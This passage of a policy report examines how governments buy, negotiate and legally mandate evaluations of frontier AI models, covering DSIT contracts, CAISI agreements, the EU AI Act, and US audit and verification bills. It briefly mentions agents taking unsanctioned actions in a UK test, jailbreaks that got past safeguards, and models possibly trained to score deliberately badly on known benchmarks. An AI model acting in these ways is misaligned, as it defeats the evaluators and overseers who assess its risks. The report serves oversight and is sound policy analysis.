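| DSIT, September 2023 | Trail of Bits | £406,100 | 1 | Direct award | "Month 2-3" |
| DSIT, January 2024 | FutureHouse | £235,084 | 1 | Direct award | Not stated |
| DSIT, February 2024 | Pattern Labs | £195,434 | 1 | Direct award | About 12 weeks |
| DSIT, October 2024 | Smarter Society | £2.3 million | Not stated | Purchasing system | 5 months |
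| DSIT, December 2024 | Capgemini | £1.875 million | Not stated | Purchasing system | 3 months |
| DSIT, July 2025 | Rethink Priorities | £5 million | 18 | Purchasing system | Not stated |
| DSIT, October 2025 | SaferAI | £63,543 | 1 | Direct award | Not stated |

The "purchasing system" is a list of suppliers that the government has already approved. A department can run a competition among them or, in some cases, buy directly. Buying this way is much faster than an open tender. Bids for the evaluation fund closed on 9 October 2024 and the contract started 12 days later, whereas the Commission took more than four months from its deadline to the start of work. But a good evaluator that isn't on the list can't bid and may never hear of the contract.

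Eighteen bids for one contract, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms, suggest that the market had grown by 2025. But the £5 million contract was large and loosely described, which attracts generalists. A few months later, DSIT again found only one possible supplier for a narrow piece of specialist work. A direct award doesn't prove that nobody else could have done the job, though, since the department never invited others to try. Signs of a real shortage would be an open competition for a specific test that draws only one serious bid, or the same few names on several governments' contracts. SaferAI works for both the UK government and the European Commission. FAR.AI leads the Commission's CBRN work and is a subcontractor on its manipulation lot. SecureBio has sold biological evaluations to both CAISI and the Commission. If two governments get the same answer from the same evaluator,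 the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

Tenders leave a public record, which partnerships often don't. Anyone can look up whom DSIT hired, at what price and how many others bid. But the record has gaps. DSIT published its notice about the evaluation fund a year after awarding the contract, and another notice is titled "235084", which is the price. Because Smarter Society and Capgemini were intermediaries between DSIT and the evaluators, the notices for their contracts don't identify who wrote the tests or how much of the money those evaluators received. A second official record, from Contracts Finder (2024), lists a value of £293,151 for what appears to be the Pattern Labs contract. That is exactly one and a half times the original figure, so DSIT probably extended the work by half, but neither record gives a reason for the difference. SecureBio's announcement describes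 its sale to CAISI only as a major contract that came before the European one, and gives no price or date.

A buyer that wants the benefits of a public record should require intermediaries to report every evaluator they pay and how much they pay each one. The buyer can publish those names and amounts even if it has to keep the tests secret.

### Scoring the bids

For the £5 million contract, DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value (wider benefits to society) 10%. These weights determine how much better a more expensive bid must be to win. Under a common formula, the cheapest bid gets full marks for price and each other bid gets marks in proportion. If one evaluator bids £4 million and another bids £5 million, they receive 20 and 16 points for price. Assuming equal social value, the more expensive evaluator wins if it leads by more than 4 of the 70 points for quality.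 If price counted for 50 points and quality for 40, it would need to lead by more than 10 of the 40. A low weight on price makes sense for evaluations because careless work can do a lot of harm.

Scoring weights only help if the buyer can recognise quality. Bids are mostly written promises, and a consultancy with a practised bid team can write more persuasive ones than a group of researchers. A buyer can reduce this advantage by asking each finalist for five sample test tasks, with the transcripts and scores from running them on a public model. The buyer should pay finalists for the sample, or small evaluators will drop out.

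Award criteria mean little when there is only one bidder. DSIT lists price as the sole criterion for the FutureHouse, Pattern Labs and Trail of Bits contracts, although it had no other price to compare with. In the SaferAI notice, it gives both technical quality and price a weight of 100. A buyer making a direct award has to judge value another way, for instance by asking how many staff days the price covers and comparing the daily rate with those in earlier contracts.

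The price a department pays can also differ greatly from what it planned. DSIT estimated the Rethink Priorities contract at £2.5 million and signed it for twice that. The advertised range for the evaluation fund was £0 to £5.3 million, which is too wide to give bidders much help in planning how many people to hire.

### Vetting the supplier

Buyers usually ask bidders for evidence of past projects, financial accounts and enough staff. These checks protect against a supplier that collapses halfway through the contract, but they favour organisations that governments already know. Technopolis, for example, had previously helped the AI Office prepare its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Small evaluators can get round this problem by bidding together, as the six organisations in the CBRN group did. The buyer then has to check that the specialists named in the winning bid will do the work,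 and should name them in the contract.

The buyer should also ask evaluators of dangerous capabilities how they store sensitive information and isolate the agents they test.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models often got it by working with developers. SecureBio, which is building tests for the Commission, has also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, though nothing suggests that it has biased SecureBio's work.

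Excluding everyone with ties to developers would leave very few bidders. It is more practical to require bidders to disclose all payments, free computing and model access they have received from developers in the past two years, and to bar an evaluator's staff from assessing for the government any model they have tested for its developer. The buyer should worry if a bidder refuses to name its clients, or if a contractor's reports are consistently milder about its clients' models than about others with similar scores.

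The European Commission was still working on its standards for evaluators after it had chosen its own contractors. In mid-2026 it invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified evaluators should be when developers engage them. It has since published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The requirements would apply to evaluators working for developers, but it would be odd if the Commission held its own contractors to a lower standard.

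### Accepting the work

At acceptance, the buyer confirms that a delivery meets the contract and becomes obliged to pay for it. This is the buyer's best chance to get poor work corrected, but only if the contract already contains conditions that the supplier could fail to meet. Wording such as "to the satisfaction of the AI Office" makes disputes likely. The table lists suggested conditions that are firmer, for the kinds of work in the Commission's tender.

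| Delivery | Condition for acceptance |
|---|---|
| Risk model and thresholds | For each threshold, the contractor gives the test, the score and the decision that the score should trigger |
| New test set | The buyer's staff can run it without help on two public models and reproduce the contractor's scores within an agreed margin |
| Existing public tests | The contractor states which ones current models have already mastered and which ones may have leaked into training data |
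| Red-teaming | The buyer receives a full log, including failed attempts, with the hours and computing spent on each area |
| Regular briefings | The contractor identifies which of the buyer's tests each new development affects and proposes a change |

Buyers also need to know how human experts score on the same test as the model. A model that gets 60% might be far better or far worse than a trained virologist, and the buyer can't set a sensible threshold without knowing which. SecureBio's tasks include this human baselining, and a contract for a new test set should too, with a minimum number of experts and a description of their qualifications.

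Payment should follow the same stages. The buyer can pay part of the price when the risk model is finished, part when its own staff have run the tests, and the rest once the supplier has fixed the faults that appear in first use. Holding back too much will hurt a small nonprofit that has salaries to pay, so the buyer should promise a quick decision at each stage. For open-ended red-teaming, the buyer should pay for the agreed time once it has checked the log.

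All of this assumes that the buyer employs someone who can reject poor work. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that EU countries were losing technical experts to better-paying companies, according to the Future of Life Institute newsletter. He was talking about national regulators, but the AI Office recruits from the same pool. A buyer that has never rejected a delivery or asked for a correction may have excellent suppliers, but it is more likely that nobody is checking the work closely. DSIT's purchase from SaferAI is a cheap precaution against the same weakness. For about £64,000, roughly 1% of the value of the Rethink Priorities contract, the institute got an outsider to examine how it assesses risk.

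### Owning the tests

The demand for tools "private to the Commission" is one of the strongest arguments for a tender. A government that owns a secret test set can use it on every company's models and keep using it after changing contractors.

The contract has to separate new material from what the supplier already owned. SecureBio will presumably still own its Virology Capabilities Test, so the Commission needs a licence to keep using it after the contract ends. For new tests, the buyer should receive the questions, answers, baseline data and instructions, as well as the grading software, because a test is of little use to the next contractor without it.

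Owning a test doesn't guarantee that its questions stay secret. The people who wrote the questions remember them and may soon write similar ones for another client. The contract can forbid them to reuse the questions, but can hardly forbid them to use what they learned about which problems are difficult for models. The test may also leak during use, because running it on a developer's servers sends every question to the developer. The access terms should therefore forbid logging. A leak is likely if a new model does much better on the private test than on freshly written questions of the same difficulty.

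Secrecy also prevents independent researchers from looking for mistakes in the questions, and a company accused of building a dangerous model will reasonably want to know how the Commission reached that conclusion. The Commission could publish the method, the baselines and a few retired questions without revealing the other questions.

### Getting the model

FAR.AI has promised the AI Office assessments of frontier models, but winning a tender doesn't give it access to them. The AI Office has the legal power to demand access and can in principle use it on its contractors' behalf, whereas DSIT has to rely on developers' consent. None of DSIT's seven notices mentions who will provide the models. This matters a great deal when the contract is to run tests, though it may not when the contract is only to write them.

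The failure is easy to miss because the supplier can meet every deadline without getting access to the unreleased model. The government receives a polished test suite, but results only from models that any customer could already use. To avoid paying for evaluations that never happen, the buyer should set separate prices for building a test and running it, and pay for running it only once the supplier has received the agreed access. It should also pay a modest fee to keep the supplier's specialists available in the meantime, since the supplier can't hold them for free.

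## Testing jointly with developers and other governments

A government that wants to test an unreleased model usually needs a partnership with its developer. The developer provides early access, the government provides knowledge and tests that the developer lacks, and usually neither pays the other. Unlike a buyer with a purchase contract, who can demand the full report by a fixed date, partners have to negotiate who sees the results first and who may publish them.

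### How a joint test works

The developer mainly contributes the model, often with fewer safeguards or none. It can also lend engineers who know how to set the model up.

Governments contribute secret knowledge about hostile actors, along with specialists who can use it. In the United States, experts from several agencies advise on CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and NIST allows evaluators from across government to take part. A state institute can also compare models from different companies. The AI Security Institute periodically runs its tests on publicly available models and on people so that it can interpret a model's score. Developers can test their rivals' released models, but only a government that has access agreements with several developers can compare their unreleased models.

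Developers don't want to hand over their models' files, and governments don't want their secret test questions to end up in training data. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Until such methods are reliable, one side has to trust the other's promise not to keep copies.

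The developer normally hears the results first, which lets it repair a weakness before attackers learn about it. The UK institute counts feedback on specific attacks among the main benefits of outside testing. But the developer can also use the delay to release and advertise the model before the public hears of any problem. A government can limit this by agreeing on a publication date in advance, with a short extension for weaknesses the developer is still repairing.

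Findings can also appear in the developer's model card, the document that describes a new model and its tests. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that the UK institute has been better at the work. That may be right, but CAISI's findings could also have been classified, or the developers could have left them out. If a government relies on model cards to publish its findings, the developer controls which ones appear and how they are described.

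### American agreements since 2024

| Date | Parties | What they agreed | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research | A summary of the terms, and in November a joint US-UK evaluation |
| February 2025 | US institute with Scale AI, a data company | Jointly designed tests, which Scale runs for developers | An announcement; each developer decides whether to share its results |
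| March 2026 | CAISI with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies | Help with testing AI before agencies use it | A promise of guidelines and checklists |
| May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Tests before and after release, including in classified settings | An announcement, which soon disappeared from the department's website |
| August 2026 | The White House's framework for AI developers | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Nothing by 10 September |

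The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first agreements were separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) reports that they covered access to models and research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding. The institute therefore probably could not have sued a company for withholding a model.

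By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations through these partnerships, including some of models that were still unreleased. Three new agreements and the renegotiated older ones gave it arrangements with five of the leading American developers.

The Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website less than a week after publishing it, and Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The text, which was only a summary, survives in NIST's email bulletin.

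In June, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) created a second route for testing. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Treasury and the security agencies lead the work, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, through NIST's director.

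A government thinking of copying this should note that "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would comply. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The classified benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never qualify. Testing it would then depend on CAISI's own agreements.

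CAISI's position within the government is unsettled. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. Transformer's sources said in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models, so the partnerships appear to have continued despite the upheaval, but developers that signed with a technical agency may now be dealing with the White House.

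### Britain's tests, alone and with the Americans

The US and UK institutes also have a memorandum of understanding with each other. In 2024, they ran separate but complementary tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, covering its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development. Both found that publicly known jailbreaks could get past the safeguards.

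Two governments can divide a test in this way or both run the same one. Dividing it covers more dangers in the same number of days, which helps when the model is about to be released. Having both run the same test is better for catching mistakes. If the British team measures biology with one set of questions and the American team with another, a difference between their scores may only mean that one set is harder.

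The British institute has kept publishing its results, but in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own. The British institute's April report on Mythos Preview gave the model's success rate in a simulated network attack, which is useful to ministers without giving attackers much help. Such reports should also state how many days the testers had and which safeguards were on, so that readers can tell how much to trust a reassuring result.

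CAISI's work on Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, shows that even a good test may matter little if the testers lack access to the people making the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested a model only days before the government forced that model offline, and that its findings seem to have had little influence. Officials and business leaders with access to the president fought over the decision. The UK institute has closer ties to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

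The same episode reveals a risk for every government outside the United States. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration made Anthropic suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Taken literally, that includes the staff of a foreign testing institute. If Britain or Japan makes an agreement with an American developer, it should therefore also reach an understanding with the American government, since the developer can't promise access that the government may forbid.

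### Adding a third member

In February 2025, the US institute made Scale AI the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Scale AI is a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers. Its research arm and the institute were to write the tests together, in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer of any size could then have Scale AI test its model once and choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own expensive testing facilities and would still struggle to meet demand.

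Under this arrangement, the government designs tests instead of running them. That could suit routine measurements, which don't require secret knowledge or the institute's few specialists. It could also help smaller developers, because until then the institute's voluntary testing had involved only large companies.

Letting developers choose whether to share their scores is a serious flaw, though. If ten developers took the test and only the six with good scores shared them, the institute would get too favourable a picture of the industry. It could treat an unshared score as a bad sign only if it knew who had taken the test. Scale also sells to the companies it would be testing, and the announcement doesn't mention who pays for a test.

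It is unclear whether any developer used the scheme or whether it led to any published evaluations. Neither Scale's announcement nor FedScoop's report on it mentions a commitment to publish. A government that tries a similar scheme should at least require the evaluator to report every model it tests, even if the scores stay private.

In March 2026, CAISI made an agreement with another government body, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can try out AI models. CAISI is to supply software and advice on methods, while the GSA contributes its reach across the government and everyday work in which to test the models. According to the GSA, the two will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies, which should save those agencies from repeating the work.

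The partnership addresses a different question from the tests of unreleased models. An agency choosing an AI assistant needs to know whether it handles a benefits claim correctly, and testing whether the model can attack a network won't help much with that. But companies want to sell to the GSA, which gives it leverage that CAISI lacks. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that the GSA was drafting a contract clause that would give the government a right to evaluate the AI systems it buys. A developer that could refuse a test requested by CAISI might accept the same test as a condition of a large sale.

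The clause also shows how a partner's aims can change what gets tested. Under the draft, government tests would cover "unsolicited ideological content" as well as safety and truthfulness. The GSA didn't answer FedScoop's questions about its scoring method or whether it would publish results.

### When many governments run the same test

By early 2025, an international network of AI safety institutes had ten members, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Canada. In one joint exercise, institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages to find out whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. They divided the work largely by language, so each team had a task the others could not easily do. Native speakers and a language model acting as an automatic grader both reviewed the answers. Their verdicts didn't always agree, so a team that relied on the grader alone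 could have reported a different result from a team that read the answers.

Two competent teams can get different results because of ordinary choices. One may write better prompts or build better software around the model. The teams may use different settings for how much the model's answers vary, or give their automatic graders different instructions. The AI Security Institute warns that the effort a team puts into drawing out each model's abilities also affects whether results are comparable. Its free testing software, Inspect, lets two institutes run exactly the same code, but they still have to agree on the settings.

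Some disagreement between teams' results is due to chance. Suppose a model's true success rate on a difficult task is 30% and each of several teams gives it ten attempts. A team will see three successes on average, but it has about a 15% chance of seeing one or none and about the same chance of seeing five or more. One government might therefore call the model harmless and another call it alarming, even though both ran the same test correctly. The teams should agree on the number of attempts beforehand and pool their results before they debate methods.

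A joint exercise on released models is good practice for the teams and an easy way to find such problems. It is weaker evidence of how the network would handle an unreleased model, because the developer would have to trust every member with access, and some tests would use intelligence that the governments don't share with each other.

### Weaknesses, and what defenders reply

Access is voluntary, and a developer can withdraw it. Developers have reasons to keep providing it, since they get expert feedback and a more credible product, and the 40 evaluations suggest that they mostly do. But those reasons are weakest when a government expects to find something damaging. Developers can now also point to private evaluators they have brought in themselves. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked in comments to the Associated Press what role government testing would still have if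 companies hire their own evaluators.

Governments can be unreliable partners too. CAISI's director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Such turnover makes it hard for a developer that lends a dangerous model to know who will be handling it.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a firmer legal basis and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill would make the American side of the partnership more stable, but developers still would not have to give access unless a law required it.

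Evaluators have little time to test a model before release. A full 30 days would be enough for the UK institute's automated and standard rounds but probably not for its deep round, which is meant for the most worrying models. Evaluators often get much less than 30 days, as SecureBio did with GPT-6 Astra. If there is only time for the automated round, the result is weak, because the institute describes that round as having low accuracy.

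One answer is to start testing earlier. The institute has suggested testing a model during training, once it overtakes the previous best model, and again after major updates or when outsiders discover a new way to draw out its abilities. Most of the work would then be done before the final version is ready. Testers would still need a few days with the final version, since it can differ from the unfinished one, but they could use the earlier results to decide what to check.

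Critics also fear that a government will soften its findings to keep its access or to please the industry. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press worry that CAISI's closeness to the White House will have this effect. Others say this closeness could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Nobody has shown that CAISI changed a finding, but outsiders have had no way to check since it stopped publishing in June.

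CAISI's earlier publications offer limited evidence about its independence. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish again and praised two of its evaluations, both of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI could criticise them without risking its access. An equally harsh report on an American partner would have been better evidence of independence. The British institute has come closer to providing such evidence by reporting critical findings on GPT-6 Astra and admitting that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in one of its own tests.

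The NSA's role raises a related problem, because the same official sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They would be less independent of the Defense Department, which would appoint them and which includes the NSA.

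Outsiders can't see the terms of the testing. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the administration hadn't disclosed who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of the government's policy on restricting access to models, with a classified annex if necessary.

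Secrecy is useful here because developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on a benchmark they had read, and a description of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Neither concern applies to most of the agreement. A government can publish which companies have signed, the minimum number of days it gets for testing, which versions of the model it may test, who can block a report, and how much notice either side must give before leaving. Developers may resist publication because they would have to explain any terms worse than a rival's.

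## Laws that compel access or require independent audits

A government can also require developers by law to accept evaluation. It can give its own officials the right to test models, or make each developer hire an outside auditor. Another option is to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which compete to check whether developers meet safety outcomes that the government sets.

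The EU's AI Act gives officials the right to test AI models. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires independent audits. California's SB 813 lets evaluators apply for official status as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require annual audits of large developers and add licensed IVOs for the very largest. The table compares these measures with the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

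| Measure | Who is covered | Who picks and pays the evaluator | What must be published | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The European Commission | No duty to publish the evaluation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million the year before | The developer | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
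| California SB 813 | Nobody has to be evaluated | Whoever wants the evaluation | No compulsory evaluation to publish | None for going without an evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The same training threshold, plus revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | The developer | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | $1 million per violation per day |
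| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The same training threshold, plus revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | The developer picks a licensed IVO and presumably pays it | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord | Six signatories | The company | No legal duty | None |

The penalties differ widely. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year could be fined up to $600 million in Europe. In Illinois, it could be fined at most $1 million for a first violation, which it earns in about 26 minutes. It could treat the Illinois fine as a fee for skipping the audit, though it would still have to explain itself to customers and the press. Under the FRONTIER Act, refusing for a year could cost it $365 million.

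### When the state does the testing

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 92 of the EU AI Act. The article lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it demanded from the developer aren't enough to determine whether the developer is complying with the Act. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing, possibly including the contractors from its tender.

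These grounds suit an investigation better than routine testing, and nothing in the article requires developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a new model. The Act also doesn't require developers to hire their own evaluators, a step NPR describes as only a recommendation. A stricter bill proposed by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

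A legal right of access gets the tester a model, but not necessarily the developer's help in testing it. A developer under investigation has little reason to explain which settings bring out the model's most dangerous abilities, or to let the tester work with the engineers who know. Article 92 also doesn't expressly mention versions of a model without safeguards, which CAISI frequently receives under its voluntary agreements. The AI Office would have to argue that its general right to technical access covers them.

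The power is therefore probably most useful as a threat to get developers to agree to decent terms. Article 92 leaves room for this by letting the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands access.

### When the developer must hire an auditor

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Each year, developers must hire a third party to audit their compliance with these duties.

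The audit examines paperwork and management more than the model itself. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any serious departures and assesses the company's internal controls. A developer could pass by following a weak framework, and the auditor could complete the audit without running any tests.

The access rules fit this narrow purpose. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", but didn't mention staff or computer systems. The FRONTIER Act, whose annual audit is otherwise almost identical, gives auditors access to both. Under either, the developer may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Illinois officials can ask for the audit report, but the developer may give them a redacted version.

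The law forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. It also requires every large developer to produce a signed report each year, at little cost to the state. A government with its own testing team could use these reports to decide what to examine.

### When the state licenses the verifiers

SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It lets a state agency designate organisations as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use an IVO, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

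An earlier version of SB 813 would have encouraged developers to take part by shielding them from liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body, according to Weil (2026) in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Kalkar and colleagues mention no such incentive in the law that passed, so California IVOs may attract few customers despite their official title.

Other states are trying smaller rewards for verification. Connecticut's pilot scheme will approve up to five independent verification organizations, and companies that pass their checks can use the result as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would have courts presume that a verified developer took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise.

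The FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to choose a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. To get a license, an evaluator would have to submit a plan describing its methods and staff to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and demonstrate independence from the AI industry.

At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the proposed fixes are enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, according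 to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

This is much closer to an evaluation than the Illinois audit is, because the IVO judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models used only inside the company. But developers don't have to wait for its report before releasing a model. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a model about every two months, so a developer could release three between reports. The IVO would have to issue an extra report within seven days of concluding that new capabilities had made an earlier finding invalid, but this helps only if the IVO learns about those capabilities in time.

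The duty to hire an IVO would begin no sooner than a year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its licence, and would never begin if none qualifies. The bill would also override the Illinois law and similar laws in other states.

The FRONTIER Act may not pass. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees in July, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that companies objected to the auditing rules in an earlier draft.

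None of these American measures will force an audit before 2028 unless Congress acts quickly. For now, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an outsider assess their safety practices. The accord's one advantage over the Illinois law is that it can start now. A company could keep the promise of an outside assessment by asking a friendly firm a narrow question, and would face no legal penalty for breaking it.

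### The case for a market in verification

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea behind independent verification organisations (IVOs) under the name "regulatory markets". *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, argues that governments adapt too slowly and lack the technical knowledge to turn a public demand for safe AI into workable requirements. Companies have the knowledge, it says, but no democratic authority to decide what risks everyone else should bear. Hadfield and Freedman would have the government set the outcomes while competing IVOs work out how to test for them. If an IVO's methods become obsolete, the government can revoke its licence.

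An IVO could change its tests whenever the models change, which would avoid the outdated specifications that public tenders can produce. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for the same flexibility, because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law.

Supporters also expect competition to improve the tests. *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a report by Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, describes a February 2026 workshop where panellists complained that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge after hundreds of exchanges. Fathom predicts a "race to the top", but the panellists conceded that industry demand for independent checks was still too weak.

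Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose their verifiers, so verifiers compete to please developers. The historical precedents that Hadfield and Freedman cite don't settle whether competition would help. Their main financial example is FINRA, a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under government supervision. Brokers can't leave FINRA for a more lenient regulator, so its record is evidence for supervised private regulation but provides little evidence about a market of competing verifiers.

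The government also has to define the outcome. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO applying this test might have to decide how large a chance of mass death is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research. Hadfield and Freedman want to keep this kind of value judgement in public hands. Unless the Under Secretary settles the question in regulations, the bill would leave it to a private firm that the developer hired.

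### Who checks the verifiers?

Supporters of IVOs expect the threat of losing a licence to deter lenient verdicts. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that a government can only carry out this threat if its officials can second-guess technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies. A government with such officials would have much less reason to outsource the work.

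Checking takes fewer people than testing, which answers part of this objection. Suppose five developers each receive two reports a year. Officials who repeat two of those ten assessments do a fifth of the work, and every IVO has to be careful because it doesn't know which two they will choose. Kalkar and colleagues propose such reviews, with some cases picked at random and others because the stakes are high or someone has made a credible complaint. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to validate an earlier one and consult expert panels about licences, so the government could draw on outside experts for some of the expertise it lacks.

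Licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs) would still require people who can tell which of two conflicting reports is right. The bill would have the Under Secretary revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the advice. Only a strong technical team could establish that the protection was inadequate before a disaster, while revoking the licence might still help prevent one.

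The small number of developers also weakens the case for outsourcing. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only a "handful of companies". A government could test the models of five companies itself, and the UK's institute already does work of this kind.

A better argument for IVOs is that they can pay more than the civil service and don't depend on one agency's budget or leadership. CAISI's recent troubles make that argument quite strong in the United States, but they also make it harder to believe that the same government would supervise IVOs well.

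### Insurance instead of a licence

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and leave the safety checks to insurers. Insurers would have reason to judge the danger accurately, since they would pay for the resulting harm if they underestimated it and lose customers if they overestimated it. An insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, charge more when a model is hard to evaluate, and refuse to continue coverage until the developer fixes a problem. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, which requires no expertise in AI.

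In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works because their customers are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. But the victims of an AI cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer.

The FRONTIER Act does almost the opposite. It makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless wilful misconduct by the IVO caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few small evaluators could afford to take the work. But with this immunity, a merely careless IVO would risk its licence and reputation but would not have to pay damages for the catastrophe.

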